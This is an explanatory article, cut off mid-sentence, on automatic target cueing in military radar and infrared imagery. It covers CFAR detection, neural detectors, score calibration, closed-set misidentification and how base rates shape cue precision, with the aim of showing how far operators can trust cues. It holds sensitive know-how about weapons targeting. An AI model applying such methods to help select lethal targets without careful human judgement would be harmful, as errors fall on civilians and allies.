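# Automatic target cueing from radar and imaging sensors, and how far operators can rely on it

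## What a target cue is and what the operator does with it

In automatic target cueing, software searches radar and camera images for objects that a military force may want to attack, such as missile launchers, tanks or ships, and marks the places where one may be. The mark, called a cue, is usually a box on the operator's screen, but a cue can also be a sound or a vibration. Software that also classifies the object, for example as a tank or a truck, performs automatic target recognition (ATR). When a person makes the decision based on the software's output, engineers call this aided target recognition (AiTR). Ratches (2011), in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks*, uses ATR only for machines that act with no person in between, such as the homing head of a missile, but many writers also use it when a person decides.

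Air forces wanted cueing because their crews ran out of time. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers across fairly open, barren country. No evidence emerged that it destroyed a single one, according to *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997). A launch is impossible to hide, but the vehicle can drive off within three to five minutes of it. Sensors also deliver more imagery than people can search. Ratches judged in 2011 that people were still much better than algorithms at telling targets from background, but too slow for the amount of imagery. He cites measurements in which aided operators needed about a tenth of the time, a figure that comes partly from a 1996 Army conference paper.

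### From the sensor to the decision

A radar echo goes through several stages before it leads to a decision to fire, as the programme behind the study by See and colleagues shows. In early 1995 the US Air Force flew an F-15 fighter with a modified radar and an infrared targeting pod over a Scud launcher parked at three sites in Florida, to collect images for developing cueing software. In the planned system, the radar first maps a patch of ground. Software then draws boxes around spots on the map that stand out statistically from their surroundings, and the radar maps the likely ones again at finer resolution. Finally, the infrared camera images the same place.

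The operator then has to find the marked object, decide what it is, and compare that judgement with other information, such as a report of a launch nearby, the positions of friendly units, or data from a second sensor. Ratches gives the example of an unattended acoustic sensor that supplies a tank's computer with evidence that the marked object is another tank. Someone with the authority to fire decides whether to do so only after these steps, and that person may be a commander who never saw the screen.

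See and colleagues reproduced the operator's part of this process in the laboratory. Twelve volunteers looked at radar maps of 480 by 480 pixels, half of which had four small white boxes on the green image. They clicked where they thought the launcher was and rated their confidence from one to six. They could switch the boxes off or choose an object without a box. A cue in this arrangement is a suggestion about where to look first, and an operator who treats it as an answer skips most of the process.

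### What radar and infrared images show

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out its own radio pulses and combines the echoes collected along the flight path into a detailed image of the ground. It works at night and through cloud. The image looks like a grainy photograph taken from above, but its brightness shows how much of the pulse each surface returned to the aircraft, not colour or sunlight. Metal edges and corners return much of it and look bright, while a smooth road deflects it away and looks dark. A vehicle therefore appears as a few bright dots, and their pattern changes when the vehicle turns or the aircraft approaches from another side. Echoes from many small surfaces also interfere and cover the image with a salt-and-pepper grain called speckle, and tall objects seem to lean towards the radar. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025)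 lists speckle, geometric distortion and complex scattering among the reasons why people find such images hard to read.

Volunteers' results on the Florida images indicate how hard it is to find a target without cues. At a resolution of about four feet, the launcher, which was more than 43 feet long, covered about ten pixels. The experimenters advised the volunteers to look for three bright returns close together and to judge by length, the launcher's most distinctive feature at that scale. A German MAN truck stood nearby as a confuser (an object that resembles the target to the sensor). It had the same engine position and number of axles as the launcher and was similar in size. Without cues, the volunteers found the launcher in 95% of the images from open ground, 80% of those beside a line of trees and 63% of those among scattered pines and scrub, although no tree hid the vehicles. Their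 average time for a correct answer rose from 3.2 to 8.4 seconds across the three settings. None of the twelve volunteers had operated radar in service, and trained analysts might do better. But every image contained the launcher, so the volunteers never had to decide that a scene was empty, as most scenes are in practice.

See and colleagues report that in an earlier study with images from the same flights, operators detected targets better at a resolution of four feet than at 8.5 feet, the finest resolution that the F-15E fighter's radar then offered in service.

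An infrared imager, often called FLIR ("forward-looking infrared"), forms an image from the heat objects give off. Outlines stay closer to what the eye expects, but Ratches notes that a thermal image is still unfamiliar to ordinary human vision. The same vehicle looks different by day and by night, in different seasons, after rain, or when it has just driven or fired.

### From "something is there" to "this is a lawful target"

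Engineers rank the claims a person or program can make about an object by how specific they are. Detection means claiming only that something of possible interest is at a place. Classification puts the object in a broad class, recognition puts it in a narrower one, and identification names its type. In Ratches's examples, classification distinguishes a tracked vehicle from a wheeled one, recognition a tank from a truck, and identification an American M1 tank from a Soviet-designed T-72. He adds "fingerprinting" for singling out an individual vehicle, such as the car used to plant a roadside bomb.

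Not all writers use "detection" and "classification" the same way. Zhou and colleagues use "classification" for everything after detection, down to telling a Boeing 737 from an Airbus A330, whereas early radar researchers often used "detection" only for the first coarse pass over the image. A buyer can learn little from a detection rate without knowing which of these steps it covers.

Each level requires more detail than the one below. In 1958 John Johnson related the levels to the number of lines that a sensor resolves across the target. Kuperman (1980) reports in *Sensor-Aided Target Acquisition Simulation Studies*, a survey that covers television and infrared sensors but not radar, that recognition took eight lines on average over nine types of target. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015) explain in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* that later models added weather, scene content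 and the object's placement. An image can therefore be good enough for a cue but far too poor for the operator to confirm what the cue marks.

Even a correct identification does not settle whether to fire. A T-72 may belong to an ally, and a truck of a known make may carry soldiers or refugees. Ratches observes that detecting a human being may once have been enough, but soldiers now have to judge whether the person is hostile, and he ranks identifying intent among the most difficult tasks. The US Army report *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets, Urban Operations* revised the definitions of all four acquisition levels for urban operations. Under the law of armed conflict, the decision to fire depends on what an object is, where it is, how the enemy uses it or intends to use it, and what harm an attack would do to civilians nearby. A cue that a vehicle is present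 is based on a shape or a pattern of echoes, which does not show most of what would make the vehicle a lawful target.

### Hits, false alarms and the word "reliability"

When software or a person examines a place, there are four possible outcomes. The table uses an invented example of 1,000 places, 20 of which hold a target.

| | Target present | No target present |
|---|---|---|
| **Marked** | Hit: 18 | False alarm: 49 |
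| **Not marked** | Miss: 2 | Correct rejection: 931 |

The hit rate is 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Neither number means much alone, since anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by marking everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with decisions under noise, therefore separates two things. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), expresses how well an observer tells targets from non-targets:

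d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is zero. In the example, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.05) is −1.64, which gives a d′ of about 2.9. Pure guessing gives a d′ of zero. The criterion, c, expresses how readily the observer says "target". It is minus one half of the sum of the same two z values, or about 0.18 here. A positive value means the observer is somewhat reluctant to say "target". An observer with the same d′ and a laxer criterion might find 19 of the 20 targets but also mark about 98 empty places. See and colleagues print both formulas with the signs reversed, evidently because they measure z from the other end of the curve, but the quantities are the same.

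This kind of false-alarm rate requires a count of non-targets, but a landscape has no fixed number of non-target places to count. Engineers therefore often count false alarms per image or, as Ratches explains, per square degree of view for ground sensors and per square kilometre for airborne ones. When every image contains a target and the observer only has to say which object it is, researchers can still get d′ from published tables, using the share of correct choices and the number of candidates. See and colleagues did this by assuming that their three vehicles were the only candidates. Such values depend on that assumption and are not comparable with values from tasks in which the target may be absent.

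"Reliability" is the most troublesome of these terms because researchers define it differently. Some mean the share of all outputs that are correct, which in the table is 949 out of 1,000, or 95%. Others mean cue precision, the share of marks that lie on real targets, which is 18 out of 67, or 27%. The figures differ so much because targets are rare, and the first figure includes the many empty places that the software correctly leaves unmarked. Cue precision excludes them and is the figure that matches the operator's experience.

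See and colleagues use "reliable" both ways. They describe earlier trials in which software of 50, 70 or 90% reliability named that share of ships correctly, and they call their own cueing software 0% reliable on images where all four boxes lay on clutter, meaning trees, terrain and other objects that are not targets. Their software put a box on the launcher in 67% of the 180 cued images, which is its hit rate. But each image had four boxes, so only one box in six was on the launcher. If boxes on the two accompanying vehicles also count, the share of correct boxes rises to 42%. A claim of "90% reliable" can't be interpreted without knowing what the percentage measures.

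### Why designers kept a person in the decision

Many developers' long-term aim was a fully automatic system. According to See and colleagues, they settled for less because algorithms could not cope with the variety of natural backgrounds and target orientations, and relaxing the thresholds to catch more targets often produced more false alarms than would be acceptable without a human operator. An operator could discard the false alarms. Firing at a false target wastes ammunition and, as Ratches points out, gives away the crew's position.

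These engineering reasons weaken as software improves, but the reasons that concern intent, allegiance and civilians do not weaken in the same way, because better detection reveals little more about them from an image. In either case, the person is a safeguard only to the extent that he or she checks the recommendation. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automatic recommendation without enough checking, weakens that safeguard.

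### From autocueing to learned detectors

Researchers studied how operators find targets in radar imagery before they gave operators any cues. *Synthetic aperture radar operator tactical target acquisition research*, from the late 1970s, tested 13 features of the radar, display and mission. Four of them accounted for half of the variance in the chance of finding a target: the area covered, the radar's resolution and number of looks, and the resolution and size of the display.

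In 1980 D. C. Fulkerson published an early trial of what he called autocueing. According to See and colleagues, observers searched SAR images for missile sites, depots, convoys and armoured battalions, and a cue always marked the true target, together with one, four or eight false ones. People did significantly better than with no cues only when there was a single false cue, though their results with four false cues did not differ significantly from their results with one. They found more than four false cues distracting but, oddly, found too few disconcerting. The trial made cueing look better than it is in one respect, since its cues never missed a target.

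Lincoln Laboratory in the United States produced the classic design for radar recognition in 1993. According to Zhou and colleagues, it quickly screens the whole scene, then applies a closer test to reject clutter, and finally sorts what remains by type. The software in the Florida study also had a classifier, but the experimenters couldn't use its output because they lacked the images to train it. Army laboratories seem meanwhile to have been working mainly on aids for people, judging by a review of ten years of their research, *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997). As late as 2011 Ratches wrote that false alarms in ground combat could be frequent enough for operators to switch the aid off.

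That verdict is partly out of date because detectors have changed. Engineers used to specify by hand how a target appears to a sensor, but neural networks now learn this from labelled examples. Maven, the US military's system for finding objects in imagery, relies on such networks. Zhou and colleagues stress that the new methods incorporate older statistical ones, and they still call deployment in real operating environments challenging.

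The same techniques are moving into the cockpit, with a different kind of data. In a trial reported in February 2026, an F-35 flew from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada with a machine-learning model that produced its own identification on the pilot's display (Lockheed Martin, 2026). The company calls this a first for a tactical AI model in flight. The model classified emitters (sources of radio or radar signals) and did not search images. The Aviationist's *F-35 Tested with AI-Enhanced Combat Identification Capability* (2026) likewise describes it as an aid for identifying unknown emitters. After the flight, engineers labelled new emitters with an automated tool, retrained the model within minutes and loaded it for the next sortie.

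Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026) makes a broader claim in its headline than Lockheed Martin does. The article also cautions that a human stays "in the loop" for now and that good training data are scarce because unfriendly countries hide what their aircraft can do. Fast retraining helps only if the new labels are right. Lockheed Martin gave no hit rate, false-alarm rate or other measure of accuracy, so outsiders cannot say how far a pilot should trust the new line on the display.

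## How a radar or camera image becomes a list of cues

The software that placed the white boxes on the Florida radar images came from the contractor Sverdrup Technology and followed the usual order of classical radar processing. A constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detector scored every pixel by how far it stood out from its surroundings. A clustering routine then grouped the high-scoring pixels into regions, and a classifier was meant to identify the kind of object in each region.

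### The CFAR detector

A single brightness threshold works badly for a whole radar image because woodland returns far more of the radar pulse than a sandy field. A threshold low enough to catch a vehicle in the field would also mark much of the woodland. A constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector therefore sets a separate threshold for each pixel. The simplest version, which dates from 1968, averages the power of neighbouring pixels, multiplies the average by a fixed factor, and marks the pixel if its own power exceeds the result. It skips a guard ring of pixels immediately around the one being tested, because a vehicle that covers several pixels would otherwise raise its own threshold. *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery* (El-Darymli et al., 2018) recommends making the guard ring about as large as the largest object of interest.

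The factor a depends on an assumption about the clutter. Where echoes from many small surfaces add up at random, the power of a pixel follows an exponential distribution: most pixels are dim and a few are very bright. The probability that clutter with mean power μ exceeds a level t is then e^(−t/μ). If the N neighbours are independent samples of the same clutter, the probability P that a clutter pixel exceeds a times their average is

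P = (1 + a/N)^(−N)

The mean power μ has dropped out of the formula. The false-alarm probability is therefore the same over a dark field and over bright scrub, hence the name of the method. Solving for the factor gives

a = N(P^(−1/N) − 1)

With 16 neighbours and an intended false-alarm probability of 0.0001, P^(−1/16) is 1.778 and a is about 12.5, so the detector marks a pixel only if it is about 12.5 times as strong as the average of its neighbours. If the true clutter average were known, a factor of 9.2 would be enough, so the detector misses some weak targets because it estimates the average from only 16 pixels. With 56 neighbours the factor falls to 10.0, but a larger window is more likely to include a different kind of ground.

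At a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 pixels, the detector would mark about 23 clutter pixels in a 480 by 480 image, which has 230,400 pixels, even if every assumption held. Reducing that to one false pixel per image would mean raising the threshold from 12.5 to about 18.6 times the clutter average, and the detector would then miss every target with a return between those two levels.

The calculation contains no description of a missile launcher or any other target. El-Darymli and colleagues call this approach anomaly detection, in which the software models the background and reports whatever doesn't fit. *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array*, a 2025 paper, still applies the same formula, also with 56 neighbours, to find the range and speed of objects in simulated radar data.

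### What happens at a treeline

The formula holds only if all the neighbours belong to the same clutter as the pixel under test. Suppose that trees return ten times as much power as the field beside them, and that 8 of the 16 neighbours of a tree pixel lie in the field. The neighbours' average is then too low for trees, and with the factor still at 12.5, the false-alarm probability rises to about 0.0055, 55 times the intended value. For a single pixel of equally bright scrub surrounded by open ground, the probability is about 0.30.

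*Radar CFAR Thresholding in Clutter and Multiple Target Situations* (Rohling, 1983) described this effect for traffic-control radars, where the edge of a rain area produces a line of false detections. It also described the opposite error, in which a second target among the neighbours counts as clutter and raises the threshold, so that one target can mask another. In Rohling's simulation with 16 neighbours, one common variant of the detector missed two equally strong targets, however strong they were. Trees can mask a vehicle in the same way. At one of the Florida sites, the launcher stood on a road between an open field and trees 30 to 40 feet high, so a window of neighbours around it could easily include both the field and the trees.

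Engineers have several remedies, each with a weakness. One variant averages the neighbours on each side separately and uses the highest average, which reduces false alarms at an edge but makes masking worse. Using the lowest average has the reverse effect. Rohling proposed sorting the neighbours by strength and taking a value about three quarters of the way up, so that a few very bright pixels have little influence. El-Darymli and colleagues agree that this works better than plain averaging when targets are close together or the clutter is mixed. But they also report that its performance deteriorates at boundaries between different kinds of clutter, where Rohling claimed it had an advantage.

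### From bright pixels to four boxes

The CFAR stage of the Florida software produced a second image of the same size, in which each value measured how far a pixel stood out from its surroundings. The clustering routine then turned each group of pixels above a user-chosen threshold into one region of interest. Grouping is useful because a vehicle appears in a radar image as several bright returns, and the operator should get only one cue for it.

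The number of regions per image ranged from 0 to 51. See and colleagues attribute this spread to using one CFAR probability for all flights, without adjusting it for individual images. Every image contained the launcher and two other vehicles, so the detector missed all three in any image with no regions. In an image with 51, nearly all the regions must have been on trees, terrain or the metal reflectors the test team had put out. A constant false alarm rate detector is designed to hold its rate steady under an assumption about clutter, but the rate on real ground can be quite different.

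The third stage was a "mean squared error" classifier. Software of this type typically compares a region with stored examples of each vehicle and picks the type with the smallest average squared difference. It can't work without examples, so the experimenters had no output from it. They ranked the regions by CFAR value instead, left out the reflectors, and drew boxes of 10 by 10 pixels around the four strongest. They stopped at four because Fulkerson's trial and two other studies had found that operators did not tolerate more false alarms than that. The boxes therefore marked the regions with the greatest contrast, which did not necessarily look the most like a launcher.

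The 67% hit rate in that experiment doesn't measure the algorithm's performance either, because it follows directly from how See and colleagues chose the images. They had region lists for 216 image files and chose from them so that, at each site, a third of the cued images had no vehicle marked, a third had the launcher and the confuser truck marked, and a third had all three vehicles marked. This was a sensible way to study operators, but calculating the algorithm's own hit rate would require results from all the files, including those the experimenters left out.

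### Detectors that learn from examples

A learned detector performs all three stages with a neural network. People first draw a box around every object of interest in a large set of images and label its type. During training, the network proposes boxes and types for these images, and a program calculates how far the proposals are from the labels and slightly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the weights are fixed and the network can process new images. Unlike a CFAR detector, it models the target as well as the background, but nobody has written that model down, and it may include background features that happened to accompany the target in the training images.

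The procedure is the same for radar, infrared and video, but the training examples have to suit the sensor. A vehicle's infrared image changes between day and night and after driving, so the training images need to cover all of these conditions. With video, software can also link boxes from one frame to the next and discard those that appear only once. This removes false detections caused by flicker and noise, but a rock that resembles a vehicle in every frame will still be boxed.

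A detector's raw output is much longer than the list of cues an operator sees. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) notes that a detector can produce hundreds of boxes per image, each with its own score. Many of these boxes lie on the same object. Software usually removes the duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every box that overlaps it too much, and repeats the process with the remaining boxes.

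The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Two boxes of 10 by 10 pixels, one shifted sideways by two pixels, share 80 pixels and cover 120, so the value is 0.67. With a shift of four pixels, it is 0.43. If the limit is 0.5, the software deletes the weaker box in the first case and keeps both in the second. It can therefore leave only one box for two vehicles parked close together.

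Researchers use the same measure to decide whether a box counts as a hit, commonly with a minimum of 0.5 or 0.75, according to *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024). This can be misleading for a target as small as the launcher in the Florida images, because a box shifted by four pixels would count as a miss even though an operator who looked there would see the vehicle at once.

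Finally, the software drops all boxes that score below a chosen threshold, and the rest become the cues. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, a 2026 paper on fire-detection cameras, reports that common evaluations fix this threshold at values such as 0.3 or 0.5.

### Why a score of 0.9 is not a 90% chance

Training doesn't guarantee that a box with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of marking a real target. It rewards the network for giving high scores to correct answers and low scores to wrong ones, but a network can rank its boxes well while all its scores are too high. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites findings that neural detectors are inherently miscalibrated, whether or not the data resemble their training data.

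Engineers check this with labelled images that the network has not seen. They group the boxes by score and count how many in each group mark real targets. Suppose a detector draws 200 boxes with a score of 0.9, of which 120 are correct, and 800 boxes with a score of 0.2, of which 80 are correct. The first group has a precision of 60% and the second 10%. The expected calibration error is the average gap between score and precision, weighted by the number of boxes:

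(200/1,000) × |0.9 − 0.6| + (800/1,000) × |0.2 − 0.1| = 0.14

Calibration replaces the scores with the measured shares, so that 0.9 becomes 0.6 and 0.2 becomes 0.1. Engineers fit a smooth S-shaped curve (Platt scaling) or a rising staircase (isotonic regression) to the counts. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026), such corrections greatly reduced the error for every detector and dataset, and isotonic regression did better than Platt scaling.

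The correction normally leaves the order of the boxes unchanged, so it finds no additional targets. It also depends on the images used to fit it. If a new area produces ten times as many false boxes for each real target, a corrected score of 0.6 should be only about 0.13. The average error can also be misleadingly small. Adding 9,000 boxes with a score of 0.01, of which 1% are correct, would reduce the error in the example from 0.14 to 0.014 without making high scores any more trustworthy. The 2025 review mentions this crowding of boxes near zero as a drawback of the measure.

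Calibration also covers only the boxes that exist, so a missed target has no score, and an area without boxes has no estimate of the probability that it is empty. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tried to derive this probability from the scores of two common detectors. For test areas of one size, calibration reduced the error from 0.99 to 0.002. For areas of other sizes, the same correction left the error about as large as before. An operator therefore can't tell from the absence of boxes whether a valley is clear of launchers.

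### Unknown objects and the closed set

A classifier that can choose only among the types in its training data is a closed-set classifier. It usually calculates one raw value z for each type and converts the values into shares that add up to one:

share of type i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all types j)

Suppose a classifier for tanks, launchers and trucks gives an object raw values of 2, 0 and −1. It converts these to shares of 84%, 11% and 4%, and labels the object a tank. Raw values of −8, −10 and −11 give the same shares, because only the differences between them matter. An excavator that matches all three types badly, but tanks slightly less badly, can therefore be labelled a tank with a share of 84%. Some detectors also have a "background" class, so the excavator might get no box. But "background" means that nothing of interest is there, so the classifier still cannot report a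 vehicle of unknown type.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested a milder form of this problem with radar images of 40 civilian vehicle types. Shaya trained a network on 30 types at two depression angles (how steeply the radar looks down) and on the other ten at only one, then tested it on all 40 at the angle the ten lacked. The groups were rotated so that each type lacked that angle once.

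| Gap between the angles | Accuracy on missing types | Same, if no type had images at the test angle | Images of missing types labelled as one of the other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 68.6% | 71.0% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 28.7% | 41.0% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 9.0% | 22.4% | 89.5% |

At the largest gap, a fuller library made results worse for the vehicles it lacked. Shaya suggests that the network treated the look of the new angle as evidence for the 30 types it had seen there. Accuracy on those 30 types was 68.6%, so a user could easily have concluded that the system coped with that angle. Shaya calls the errors confident misidentifications, but the published figures count labels and do not include the scores. The proposed safeguard relies on the system knowing the angle of every image. The system can check how far each candidate type's nearest reference image is from that angle and pass the case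 to an analyst when the gap is large.

Open-set recognition aims to sort known objects into their types and reject the rest as unknown. One method rejects every object with a low score, but as *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains, some unknown objects get high scores. Other methods measure how far an image's internal representation in the network lies from those of the known types, so they at least account for a poor match to all of them.

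Confusers are the hardest case. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found that many methods accept unknown objects with high confidence when they resemble a known type, and that a stronger network can increase this risk. Their method, which checks for enough evidence of the specific type the classifier chose, substantially reduced these errors. They tested it on photographs of subjects including birds and aircraft, so its value for radar is unproven.

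Yang and Zhao (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based SAR Target Recognition*, report that their radar method rejected 80.3% of unknown targets, so it gave about one in five a known label. A rejection rate should be read alongside the share of known targets rejected at the same setting, because a system that rejected everything would score 100%.

### Radar foundation models

Foundation models are meant to reduce the need for labelled radar images, which are scarce. Engineers first train the model on many unlabelled images, for example by having it fill in hidden patches or produce similar descriptions for two altered copies of the same image. They then adapt it to a particular task with a smaller labelled set.

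*On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), a study from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, compared 16 models on ten ground-vehicle recognition tasks. In the first test, the models were not adapted to each task, and each new image received the label of the most similar training image. DINOv2, a model trained on ordinary photographs, averaged 29.5%, and a newer photographic model with almost 80 times as many parameters averaged only 34.4%. After further training on about 110,000 unlabelled radar images, DINOv2 averaged 61.6%. Adding about 68,000 more from ATRNet-STAR, the collection used for seven of the ten tasks, raised the average to 79.6%. Adapting this last version to each task with labelled images raised it to 84.0%, the best in the study.

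Scores varied widely around that average. The best version scored 99.4% on ATRNet-STAR's standard task with 40 vehicle types, where training and test conditions matched, but 47.6% when the test images came from new scenes. Even the lower score is probably too high. According to Shaya, the benchmark's standard and new-scene splits divide the same images in two ways, so a model trained on the standard training images had very likely already processed many of the new-scene test images, though without labels. The version whose initial training excluded ATRNet-STAR reached at most 27.1% in new scenes. On average, it did no better than SARATR-X, an earlier radar foundation model, after both were fully retrained for each task (74.4% against 75.1%). Inkawhich concludes that larger and more varied training datasets matter most, noting that radar models still train on fewer than a million images while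 the largest photographic models use billions.

Shaya's results for SARATR-X suggest that unlabelled training alone may not help in new places partly because the network relies on the ground around the vehicle. With the vehicles blanked out of MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, SARATR-X still named the right type in 79.2% of cases. A network first trained on photographs managed 73.3%, and guessing would give 10%. SARATR-X may have relied more on the ground because filling in hidden patches teaches a network the texture of terrain, though Shaya has not tested this. In new scenes SARATR-X reached 16.8%, or 26.1% when training and test images showed only the vehicle. Both networks did badly in new scenes, and the test is a poor guide to which is better, because Shaya used a single training recipe and the two types of network rank the other way round there in the benchmark's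 official results.

Newer models extend the same approach. *XuanJian-DINOSAR* (2026) describes training on 367,285 unlabelled radar images of ships, vehicles, aircraft and complex scenes. These include MSTAR and the standard training images of ATRNet-STAR, so scores on either collection would be partly due to having trained on images from it. *SAMBA* (2026) trains first on photographs and then on unlabelled radar images, and its evaluation includes four detection datasets as well as classification. Detection is closer to cueing than the task in Inkawhich and Shaya's work, which used small images already cut out around a vehicle. A model can do well on those without being able to find anything in a large scene.

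A language model can also take over the last stage, naming the vehicle. *SAR-RAG* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) gave one a searchable library of labelled MSTAR images, so that it could first compare a new image with similar ones. Accuracy was 99.24% with the library and 99.04% without it, a difference of about 14 images in some 7,000. The closest library image showed the right type of vehicle in only 77.7% of cases, which matters if an operator is meant to check the answer against it. Ramirez and colleagues also split the images at random into training and test halves. Shaya avoids such splits because images of the same vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly identical and end up in both halves, so the 99% accuracy is weak evidence of how well the system would identify a vehicle it has never seen.

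## Choosing the alarm threshold and working out what a cue is worth

A detector needs a threshold to turn its scores into cues. A lower threshold catches more real targets but also causes more false alarms from rocks, trees and trucks. Changing the threshold cannot reduce both misses and false alarms. To do that, engineers need a better detector, better images or a second sensor.

### The ROC curve

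Ratches describes how the US Army's night-vision laboratory measures the trade-off between missed targets and false alarms. The software processes test images in which the evaluators know the position of every target. The evaluators sort the software's marks by score and plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, starting with the highest-scoring mark. Each mark close enough to a target moves the curve up by one hit, and any other mark moves it right by one false alarm. Each point on the curve corresponds to one threshold. A better detector has a curve that runs higher and further to the left. A buyer can compare this curve with a second one that shows what the weapon system requires.

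The table gives four points on the curve of an invented detector that examines 10,000 objects, 20 of which are targets. Its sensitivity, d′, is about 3.6 at every threshold. The counts are averages over many such searches.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True cues | False cues | Targets missed | Cue precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 97.5% | 5% | 19.5 | 499 | 0.5 | 4% |
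| Low | 90% | 1% | 18 | 100 | 2 | 15% |
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 14 | 10 | 6 | 58% |
| Very high | 46% | 0.01% | 9 | 1 | 11 | 90% |

Lowering the threshold from high to low finds four more targets and adds 90 false cues, or 22.5 for each extra target. The next step down adds about 266 for each extra target. Most ROC curves have this shape, steep at first and then nearly flat, because the remaining targets are the ones that look most like clutter.

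A low threshold can make a detector look better than it is. Ratches and colleagues plotted the hit rates of eight algorithms against image quality, and some appeared to cope well with poor images only because their thresholds let through many false alarms. In another Army test, algorithms and people found nearly the same share of targets in fairly easy scenes, averaging 69% and 68%. But the algorithms produced 8.2 false alarms per square degree of view, about 35 times the people's 0.23. Those algorithms date from the 1990s or earlier, so the gap doesn't show how current software would compare. *Human target detection performance using synthetic-aperture radar imagery in a quasi-operational context* (Ewing, Redding and Kettler, 2007) reports the measured ROC of image analysts searching radar images, which allows a fairer comparison than a single hit rate and false-alarm rate.

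Vendors sometimes summarise the curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. The invented detector has an area of about 0.995, yet at the low threshold 85% of its cues are wrong. Most of the area comes from the part of the curve where the false-alarm rate is too high for any operator to work with. The curve for a developmental Army system in Ratches's review stops at a false-alarm rate of 0.001, which is closer to the range operators could use.

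Each curve holds only for one algorithm, one training set and one set of test scenes, a limit Ratches calls the bane of the technology. A different background or target condition can produce a different curve, so a threshold that gave 1% false alarms in the test may give 3% elsewhere.

### How much a cue raises the odds

In the example, the odds against any one object being a target are 499 to 1 before the software examines it. A cue changes these odds by a factor that depends only on the hit rate and the false-alarm rate:

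odds for a target after a cue = odds before × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

At the low threshold the factor is 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90. The odds become 90 to 499, a probability of 15%. At the high threshold the factor is 700, and the probability rises to 58%. Both cues are strong evidence, but the probability of a target before the cue was only 1 in 500.

The starting odds depend on where the operator searches, and they are often far higher in a test than in service. The next table varies how common targets are while keeping the hit and false-alarm rates fixed.

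| Share of objects that are targets | Precision, low threshold | Precision, high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 88% |
| 1 in 500 | 15% | 58% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.8% | 12% |

A test set that is half targets can thus make a detector look nearly infallible, even if 98 out of 100 of its marks would be wrong in a search for very rare launchers. Laboratory tasks often have such a mix. See and colleagues report that Entin, Entin and Serfaty showed volunteers scenes in 1996 in which, on average, half of the objects were targets. An aid that marked 90% of the targets and 40% of the other objects still helped the volunteers find more targets than they found alone. About 69% of its marks would have been correct in those scenes, but fewer than one in 200 would be correct if only one object in 500 were a target.

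Intelligence can also make a cue more reliable. If a launch report narrows the search to an area with one launcher among 100 objects, a cue at the low threshold has a 48% chance of being right, about three times the earlier figure, with no change to the software.

The lack of a cue also tells the operator something. If the detector leaves an object unmarked at the low threshold, the chance that it is a target falls from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 5,000. At the high threshold, the chance falls only to about 1 in 1,700. The low threshold is therefore better for ruling out a launcher in a valley, provided that the detector's hit rate holds for that terrain and for the way the crew has hidden the vehicle.

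### Why users need counts per area or per hour

A commander cannot tell from a 1% false-alarm rate alone how much of an operator's time false cues will take, because that also depends on how many objects the software examines. Suppose the 10,000 objects are spread over 500 square kilometres and the radar maps that area in an hour. The operator then gets 100 false cues an hour at the low threshold, one every 36 seconds, and ten an hour at the high one. In *Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation* (De Maio and Becker, 1994), Army aviators in a helicopter simulator took about eight seconds on average to accept or reject an object. At that speed, 100 false cues would take up about 13 minutes of every hour.

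Counts per image have a similar weakness, because the area an image covers can range from a field to a province. The Florida radar maps were about 0.6 kilometres on a side, so one false cue per map is 2.7 per square kilometre, or more than 1,300 over the 500 square kilometres in the example.

False alarms from ground sensors are usually counted per square degree. This leaves out distance, although the sensor's view stretches from very near the vehicle to the horizon. A square degree covers about one square metre at 60 metres, but a patch about 35 metres wide and 35 metres high at two kilometres. The count therefore has to be reported with a range and the size of the area scanned. De Maio and Becker's simulated sensor scanned 270 square degrees. A rate of 0.167 false alarms per square degree gives at most one per display in the narrow views of another study, but would give 45 in a scan of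 that size.

### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A general statistical rule is to choose the threshold that minimizes the total loss from both kinds of error, each weighted by its probability. *Deciding Between Two Simple Hypotheses*, a set of notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, illustrates the rule with a medical test for a disease of known prevalence, but the same reasoning applies to targets.

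Suppose an object has a probability p of being a target. Marking it costs (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm on average, and leaving it unmarked costs p × the cost of a miss. Marking is the cheaper choice when

p ÷ (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

The software does not observe p directly. It observes a score, and engineers can estimate from labelled images how many times more often targets produce that score than non-targets do. This number is the likelihood ratio. In terms of it, the software should mark the object when

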